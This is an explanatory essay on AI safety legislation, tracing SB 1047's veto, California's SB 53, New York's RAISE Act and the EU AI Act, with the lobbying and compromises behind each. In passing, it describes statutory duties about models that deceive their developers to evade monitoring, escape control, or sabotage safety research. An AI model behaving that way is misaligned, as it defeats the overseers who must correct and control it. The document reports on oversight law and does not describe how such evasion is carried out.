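Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that had come up with the idea for CalCompute. Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. When critics said his stake in an AI company, worth about $20 million, was a conflict of interest, he gave it away.

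The labs were divided over SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, which is hard to reconcile with some opponents' claim that the bill was a scheme by the largest companies to shut out smaller rivals. Anthropic objected to an earlier version and proposed changes. After Wiener adopted some of them, the company gave the bill lukewarm support, writing to Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Musk also supported the bill, although he had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag".

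Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" in a statement that accompanied *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The actors Mark Hamill and Fran Drescher and the director J.J. Abrams were among those who signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill.

Encode had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought the actors added numbers but little understanding, and wrote that some dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. The union's letter to the governor did dwell on AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, which SB 1047 did not address. A later open letter focused more on catastrophe.

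Supporters relied heavily on polls. A Guardian article cited six statewide surveys that gave arguments for and against the bill and found strong majorities in favor, as well as a national poll in September in which 80 percent of Americans wanted Newsom to sign. Almost everyone who paid for a poll had taken a side. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, ran several of the California polls, and the Economic Security Project, the parent of one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned the national poll. The California Chamber of Commerce paid for a survey that found more opposition than support, using a question that supporters considered absurdly loaded.

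The most credible poll, whose wording supporters and an opponent of the bill agreed on, found Californians in favor by 62% to 25%. Even in that poll, respondents were reacting to a description they had just read. Few voters choose a governor based on a bill about AI developers, so Newsom could ignore the majority with little political risk, whereas he dealt with the bill's opponents constantly.

### Newsom's reasons and the replies

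In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted much of Wiener's argument. He wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". His stated objections were to the bill's design.

Newsom's first objection was that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. GPT-5 gives this some support, since its training run was probably smaller than its predecessor's. The bill partly addressed the problem by letting the agency lower the compute threshold from 2027, but models that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed exempt. The Assembly committee had noticed this and expected the legislature to revisit that cost floor if necessary.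 Still, the objection doesn't show that imperfect coverage is worse than none. If small models are also dangerous, the obvious remedy is to add a second test that covers them.

Newsom also argued that covering only the largest models might give the public a "false sense of security". He gave no evidence that people would react this way. The same objection could be made to any rule that deals with part of a problem, including the deepfake laws he had just signed. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which is unlikely to be safer for the public.

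Newsom also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Supporters answered that the setting is the wrong basis for regulating the dangers the bill targeted. Astral Codex Ten asked whether a terrorist group that adapted a model released by Meta would comply with California's rules on applications. Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog thezvi that nobody can enforce limits on use once a developer has released an unsafe system. Newsom's argument works much better for harms such as discriminatory hiring, where the employer can be held to account. A legislature can regulate both high-risk uses and the most powerful models, as the EU's AI Act does with separate rules for each.

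His last objection was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, a phrase he did not define. Wiener called the suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence "patently absurd", given the scientists who had helped to write it. The bill would have produced some of the missing evidence, because it required developers to test their models and keep the results. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose evidence-based work Newsom praised in his veto message.

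Still, the members of Congress had a point about immature testing methods. A legal duty to test for dangerous capabilities does little good if nobody knows which tests are reliable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later described Newsom's concern as an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless and late ones may come after the damage. That description is fair, but it does not settle whether acting too early or too late is worse.

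### Too narrow for Newsom, too heavy for its opponents

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe these reasons. Opponents had spent months arguing that SB 1047 was too burdensome, and the governor then vetoed it partly for covering too little. Wiener's summary of the veto message was that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Astral Codex Ten claimed that nobody wanted to reject the bill for failing to regulate small models.

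Some opponents thought SB 1047 addressed the wrong risks. Members of Congress complained that it concentrated on extreme scenarios while "largely ignoring" misinformation and deepfakes. Newsom's veto message makes sense if he was making much the same point, that the state should regulate uses of AI and leave models alone. He had signed 17 AI bills that year, many of which regulated uses.

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which also put its main duties on the largest developers. That is hard to reconcile with his objection to SB 1047's focus on them. SB 53's duties were lighter, which suggests that their weight mattered more to him than their scope. He may also have changed his mind after hearing from experts. But Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while SB 1047 moved through the legislature, when it could easily have asked for broader coverage.

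Rules about how AI is used were no easier to pass. A bill on AI discrimination failed in the same session after nearly 100 companies, including Pfizer and Blue Shield of California, opposed it, KQED reported.

Observers gave different explanations for Newsom's veto. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes it to a pressure campaign by an industry that feared liability. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed to the technology industry's effect on California's income tax receipts. Catie Stewart, who had worked for Wiener, thought that a politician considering a run for president would not want to anger technology donors. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested that a veto may have looked like the cautious choice, because few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do and many industry voices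 were calling it dangerous.

Newsom's record suggests that he already leaned against bills like SB 1047. He vetoed bills on driverless trucks in 2023 and 2024, and he told an interviewer that month that he did not want California to lose its competitiveness in AI. White and Korte call the SB 1047 veto one of his least surprising moves of the year. If they are right, the lobbying may have reinforced a decision he was likely to make anyway. He did not always side with the industry, and the same year he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children over the objections of the Chamber of Progress. But he also described SB 1047 as the sort of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", and if he meant that literally, he was admitting that access mattered.

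### The best case against the bill: open models and liability

The strongest objection to the bill, which Newsom's message did not mention, concerns open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot then monitor or recall the copies.

Much of the early criticism was about the shutdown duty. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI professor, argued in an op-ed that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI, and both Pelosi and the members of Congress cited her. By then this criticism was out of date, because the June amendments had limited the duty to models and copies under the developer's own control.

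The bill did create a liability problem, though. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from its model and also from "derivatives", including many versions that other people had fine-tuned (trained further on new data). Responsibility passed to whoever did the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation behind the smallest covered model. In its analysis, the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many versions. Using leaked figures, it put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI says that its models start to change behavior after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, which is 65 million times fewer. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with very little further training, and the original developer might have to answer for the result.

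The ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk" would therefore have burdened open developers most. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and cut off abusive users. If an open model can help design a weapon, its developer has to remove that ability, which may be impossible, or keep the weights private. Meta had the most at stake, because training its largest open model had taken more than a third of the compute needed to reach the bill's threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, and this is how the law treats most general-purpose tools.

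Supporters had good answers to some of these objections. The August amendments required reasonable care instead of assurance, and a court would have compared a developer's precautions with those of its peers. The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Developers could already be sued for negligence under ordinary law, and SB 1047 did not change that. The two sides also disagreed about values. Someone who believes that a model could help kill thousands of people will see a limit on publishing it as the purpose of the bill.

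The August compromise also left a gap for cheaply modified models. To protect start-ups, the legislature added a $10 million minimum to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for less than that was neither a covered model nor a derivative, yet safety advocates feared this kind of cheap tampering. A court might still have held the original developer responsible for enabling harm done with such a copy, but the text was unclear. After the veto, Ball suggested that both sides split the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection, and try to agree on each.

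### The expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading AI academics would help the state develop workable "guardrails". Li, the first person listed, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley.

Li's appointment annoyed the bill's supporters. She had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, called it "ironic" to give the job to outspoken opponents of such rules and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be just as odd to exclude the people who build AI, and that the largest companies had long had the most influence.

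The group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. It published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations to write SB 53.

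## Weakening a bill so that it passes: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report on June 17, 2025. SB 1047 had tried to make developers careful by threatening them with lawsuits. The report endorsed no bill, but it recommended that developers disclose more, because outsiders know so little about frontier models. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he already had in the legislature, to follow this approach. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which borrowed much from SB 1047, that same month. Both bills became law after losing some of their strongest provisions.

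### From liability to disclosure

The group argued that labs know more than anyone else about the dangers of their models, and that the public cannot count on them to share what they know. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, quotes two historical cases behind this argument. Tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. Energy companies privately ran simulations that predicted serious harms, and the group thought outside assessment of that work could have led to better policy.

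The group therefore recommended that developers publish how they test for and reduce risks. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the government, and users could do so voluntarily. The law would also protect employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. The group called outside risk assessment "essential" because developers alone do not understand the technology well enough. It also suggested that disclosure and outside checks might lower a company's legal exposure, because the company could show in court that it had followed best practice.

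SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in May. In July Wiener added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended a social media post about the new version with "No liability".

### SB 53, duty by duty

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text that Newsom signed. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and respect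 whistleblower protections, but the law sets civil penalties only for the large ones.

The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition leaves a large gap, because the definition excludes a model that helps a human hacker attack a power grid. The July version of the bill had covered models that "assist in" a cyberattack.

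A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, and protection of the model's weights against theft. The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

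Large developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarizing their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The model cards that labs already release can satisfy this requirement.

Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Most kinds of incident count only once harm has occurred. If a foreign spy agency steals a lab's model weights, for example, the lab doesn't have to report it until the theft results in death or injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Developers must report this even if no one has been harmed, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and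 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Labs often use their most capable models themselves before anyone else can. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who work on safety risks and report a "specific and substantial danger" or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

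Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Violations include missing a report, misleading the public about risk and failing to follow one's own framework.

### What the legislature added in July and removed by September

SB 53 got stricter before it got weaker. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that on July 16 the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added several requirements, including yearly third-party audits from 2030, despite renewed objections from the technology industry. The committee's analysis justified the audits by citing the expert group's support for outside assessment and an audit requirement in New York's RAISE Act. But the committee was reading an outdated draft of the New York bill, and that requirement had been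 removed before New York's legislature voted.

The expert group had not quite asked for these audits either. It praised third-party evaluation for bringing in thousands of people with varied backgrounds to look for flaws in a model. SB 53's auditors would instead have checked whether a company followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough to check.

The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened the bill on August 29, and further amendments followed by September 5. According to a later analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". They removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Comparing the July and final texts turns up several more changes:

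- Protection for whistleblowers no longer extended to contractors, unpaid advisers and board members, or to most employees outside safety work. General California law still protects other employees who report violations.
- A ban on contracts that stop outside safety evaluators from warning the government disappeared.
- Developers no longer had to report the theft of model weights unless someone died or was hurt, or report when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds.
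- Assessments of internal use went to the state confidentially instead of onto the company's website.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The Department of Technology can now only recommend changes to the legislature.

The final version of SB 53 lowered the maximum penalty for the worst violations but raised it for minor ones. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, summarizes the change as a cut from $10 million to $1 million, which is correct for repeated and knowing violations that endanger people. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, the July text allowed only $10,000 and gave first offenders 30 days to fix the problem. The final law sets the maximum at $1 million for any violation. It also explicitly requires developers to comply with their frameworks, where the July text said "implement".

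### Who asked for the changes

There is little public record of how the amendments were negotiated. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of talks among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said on September 17, less than two weeks after the last amendments, that he could not recall many of the details. An Assembly committee later declined to release any direct communications with his office, citing a legal exemption.

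In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter to Newsom dated August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to avoid duplicating other governments' rules. PYMNTS quotes the letter's proposal to presume that companies that sign the EU's code of practice comply with the state's rules. The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. OpenAI got only a small part of what it wanted. The final law lets the state accept federal standards for incident reports in place of its own if they are at least as strict, but it makes no allowance for the European code.

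Anthropic's influence helped the bill in one respect, because the company wanted a law of this kind. In early July it had published its own proposal for transparency rules, and the Assembly committee took the $100 million revenue threshold from that proposal. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after the audits had been removed. Newsom could then point to a lab that supported the bill, which he could barely do with SB 1047.

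Trade associations still opposed the bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups as opponents on September 9. It also includes a letter from the Chamber of Progress, which called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and objected to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The bill had no such threshold by then, so the letter was probably about an earlier draft.

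The associations kept opposing the bill, so the concessions were probably meant to secure the governor's signature. The Assembly passed the final bill with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the Senate agreed 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented the law as a blueprint for other states. It is not publicly known whether he would have signed it with an audit clause that took effect in 2030.

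### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores, later a target of the industry's election spending, sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). The Senate passed it almost unanimously on June 12, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

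The legislature had already cut the bill by then. An earlier draft, published by the New York State Senate, required yearly independent audits from the day the law took effect. It also protected whistleblowers, including contractors, and made developers write a safety plan before training their first frontier model. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contained none of this. It also made it harder to hold developers responsible when a person misused a model. The developer's conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the misuse had to be foreseeable and preventable with better precautions.

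The strongest provision in the June version was a ban on deploying any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a model, so the ban applied even to models that had not been released. The attorney general could see the safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required, ask a court to stop a violation, and seek penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

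Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature would soon replace most of it. New York governors often approve a bill in exchange for a promise of amendments, which lawmakers pass the next year as a separate bill. In her memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations" imposed "without adequate specificity". The amendments were the compromise she had reached with Bores after reportedly threatening a veto. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

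The amendment passed its second chamber on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The stricter June version was due to take effect around March 19, 90 days after the December signing, so it seems to have formally been in force for about a week.

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions and framework duties, often word for word. It dropped the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the power to seek court orders and the attorney general's access to less redacted plans. Cooley also says the amendment removed audits and whistleblower protections, but those were in an earlier draft and had been cut before Hochul's changes.

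New York improved on California's law in several ways. It kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law from January 1, 2027, and can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements without another vote by the legislature. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their main owners and pay its costs. Funding is a bigger problem in California, where the Department of Justice said that it needed eight more staff and about $2 million a year, and could not carry out SB 53 without more money.

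### The four texts compared

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE, passed June 2025 | RAISE, as amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Over 10^26 operations |
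| Who has the main duties | Developers of covered models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
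| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Regular reports on internal use | No | Yes, confidential | No | Yes, confidential |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for safety staff | No | No |
| Court orders sought by the attorney general | Yes | Not in the law | Yes | Not in the law |
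| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main state body | Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

Both enacted laws also gained a requirement for regular reports on internal use, which neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act had.

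### Was the removed matter essential or unworkable?

Supporters of the stronger bills can point out that the laws now require little beyond what the largest labs were already doing. SB 53's own sponsors called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in their letter of support. A developer may conclude that its model poses a serious risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model anyway, and the law gives the state no direct way to stop it.

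Opponents of a release ban reply that "unreasonable risk" is too vague a standard to follow. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argues that RAISE gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what the phrase meant. This is an overstatement, since the attorney general could only sue, and a judge would have decided. Courts routinely apply reasonableness standards in negligence cases, but usually after an accident, when the facts are known and there is an established practice to compare against. A judge asked to block a model before release would have had to choose between experts who disagree about which tests are meaningful.

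Hochul's complaint about specificity therefore had some merit, since RAISE did not set up a body to issue guidance on the ban. However, her own amendment created an office with the power to write rules. The vagueness was a reason to have that office define "unreasonable", but she removed the ban instead. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the June version, had already called the bill "centrally a transparency bill".

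The case against audits is weaker. Commenters on the expert group's draft had warned that the field lacked standards and qualified evaluators. This was a good reason to delay audits, and SB 53 would have delayed them until 2030. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028, so at least one state thought the problem could be solved sooner. Without audits, enforcement depends on whistleblowers and incident reports, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The amendments that removed the audits also narrowed whistleblower coverage and the list of reportable incidents.

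The size of the penalties matters less than whether anyone can detect a violation, but $1 million is still small. It is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest developer that can be fined, and a much smaller share for the biggest labs. The original RAISE penalties would have started at 2 percent for a developer of the same size.

Defenders of the compromise still have two good arguments. First, SB 1047 contained nearly everything that critics miss in SB 53, but it was vetoed and so imposed no duties. Second, disclosure can support stronger rules later. Transformer suggests that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care in lawsuits over AI disasters. Ordinary negligence law would then restore some of the liability that Wiener gave up. Even OpenAI, an early critic of SB 53, asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, according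 to Alex Goryachev (2026).

### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for models with high cyber risk to have special safeguards against behavior such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released a model without them.

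OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this kind of autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

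The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI's sincerity would not settle the complaint. A court would have to decide what the framework meant when the company released the model. If the court accepts a developer's later explanation of an unclear sentence, the duty to comply will be weak. A strict reading of such sentences would give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

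The audit clause would have addressed this problem by requiring auditors to report any part of a safety plan too unclear to show whether the company had complied. Audits would not have started until 2030, too late to catch this case, but they would have given labs a reason to fix unclear passages before a release rather than after.

The complaint does count in favor of disclosure. The Midas Project could make it because OpenAI had published its framework and its assessment of the model. Before 2026, the group could only have accused the company of breaking a promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI can still reduce what the law holds it to by rewriting the disputed passage, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

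## Delaying a law already passed: the EU AI Act and Colorado

SB 53 lost its audit clause before the final vote, and New York's governor agreed on a replacement for the RAISE Act before signing the original. The European Union and Colorado delayed or replaced their AI laws later in the process, after lawmakers had passed them with fixed start dates and companies had begun to prepare. In July 2026 the EU postponed part of its AI Act. Colorado postponed its 2024 law on discriminatory AI decisions, then replaced it less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

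### How a delay can change a law

Legislatures often set a law's start date well after its passage so that companies can prepare and officials can write guidance. Under the AI Act's original timetable, in *Article 113, EU AI Act*, the bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Most other duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. To change any of these dates, the EU needs a new regulation, which the European Commission proposes and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve. If the new regulation is not in force by the old date, the duties begin. The EU's amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the August deadline.

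A bill that moves a law's start date can also change anything else in the law. A negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026), where the national governments meet, lists some questions besides the start date that were still open that April. Parliament wanted to take a group of products out of the Act's direct reach and leave them to their own safety laws. Parliament and the Council also had to settle new bans on sexual deepfakes, and which authority should supervise an AI system when the same company built the underlying model.

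Even a bill that changed only the date would have narrowed the AI Act, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. Those systems have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), selling one unit before the start date exempts every later unit of the same model. For example, if a company first sells a program for sorting job applications in November 2027, the original timetable would have required the program to meet the high-risk requirements from its first sale. Now the company can sell it to private employers for years without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The delay therefore gives developers a reason to launch before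 the new deadline.

### OpenAI's white paper

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and did not cover general-purpose models, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Lawmakers then had to decide how to classify systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. One option was to treat them all as "high-risk", which would have meant strict requirements for documentation and human oversight.

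OpenAI lobbied in 2022 to weaken the EU AI Act. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. In a seven-page white paper sent that September, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that covered systems whose output could pass for human work. It also asked for permission to make safety updates without a new official assessment, and for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

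Much of this happened. The version Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 omitted the amendment and the suggestion that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Lawmakers also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for".

The outcome matched OpenAI's requests, but the documents don't show that OpenAI caused it, and Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. OpenAI replied that policymakers had invited its comments and that it supported the Act's goals, but in May 2023 Sam Altman had told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He later withdrew the threat. Parliament still regulated the models by creating a separate category for "foundation models", the term then used for large general-purpose models, and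 requiring their developers to assess risks and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it had supported this category.

### Three governments ask for self-regulation

The national governments nearly removed those duties. By the fall of 2023, negotiators had converged on a tiered approach, with heavier duties for the most powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy rejected it, arguing in a joint paper that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. Under their proposal, developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", though without penalties it would depend on the companies' goodwill.

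Two start-ups had a clear interest in the proposal. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, publicly argued for regulating applications instead of models. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including SAP and Bosch, and the German government saw it as a national champion.

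Both companies lobbied, and the three governments ended up with a position much like theirs. But the governments also had their own reasons. They wanted Europe to have its own AI companies, and nearly all the leading ones were American. In February 2024, after the governments had endorsed the final text of the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which took a small stake in it. Several members of Parliament then complained that they had been urged to spare a European rival to Big Tech.

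### The compromise on general-purpose models

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8, 2023, after three days of talks. The Act kept binding duties and fines but split the models into two groups. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

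France, Germany and Italy did not get self-regulation, but the idea partly survived in a voluntary code of practice. The EU invited companies and outside experts to help draft the code instead of writing detailed rules itself. A developer that breaks the Act's duties still risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high threshold also helped the two start-ups at first, since neither was known to have trained a model that large in 2023.

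### Who signed the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is for the few developers of models with systemic risk, and commits them to a safety framework, risk assessment before release and, with exceptions, independent outside evaluation. Neither California nor New York requires outside evaluation.

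According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists only 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list.

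A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies, while Meta has to convince the Commission in some other way, with more paperwork and less certainty about what will be enough. xAI accepted the safety chapter, the strictest one for a frontier developer, but declined the transparency and copyright chapters, which concern documentation and training data, so it is in the same position as Meta on those two. This suggests that copyright was a bigger obstacle than catastrophic risk for at least one lab.

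### The liability directive and the request for a pause

A second EU measure on AI had failed by then. In September 2022 the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. On February 11, 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

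US Vice President JD Vance had attacked excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris that same day, so many people linked the two events. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. The timing is weak evidence of such pressure, because the withdrawal was part of the Commission's yearly work program, which it prepares well in advance. Negotiations on the directive had also been going badly for some time. Axel Voss, the member of Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected strongly and blamed industry lobbying. The loss was real but limited, because the EU had also revised its general product liability law to cover software. From December 9, 2026, that law makes producers liable for defective AI products even if they were not careless, though it covers only certain kinds of damage.

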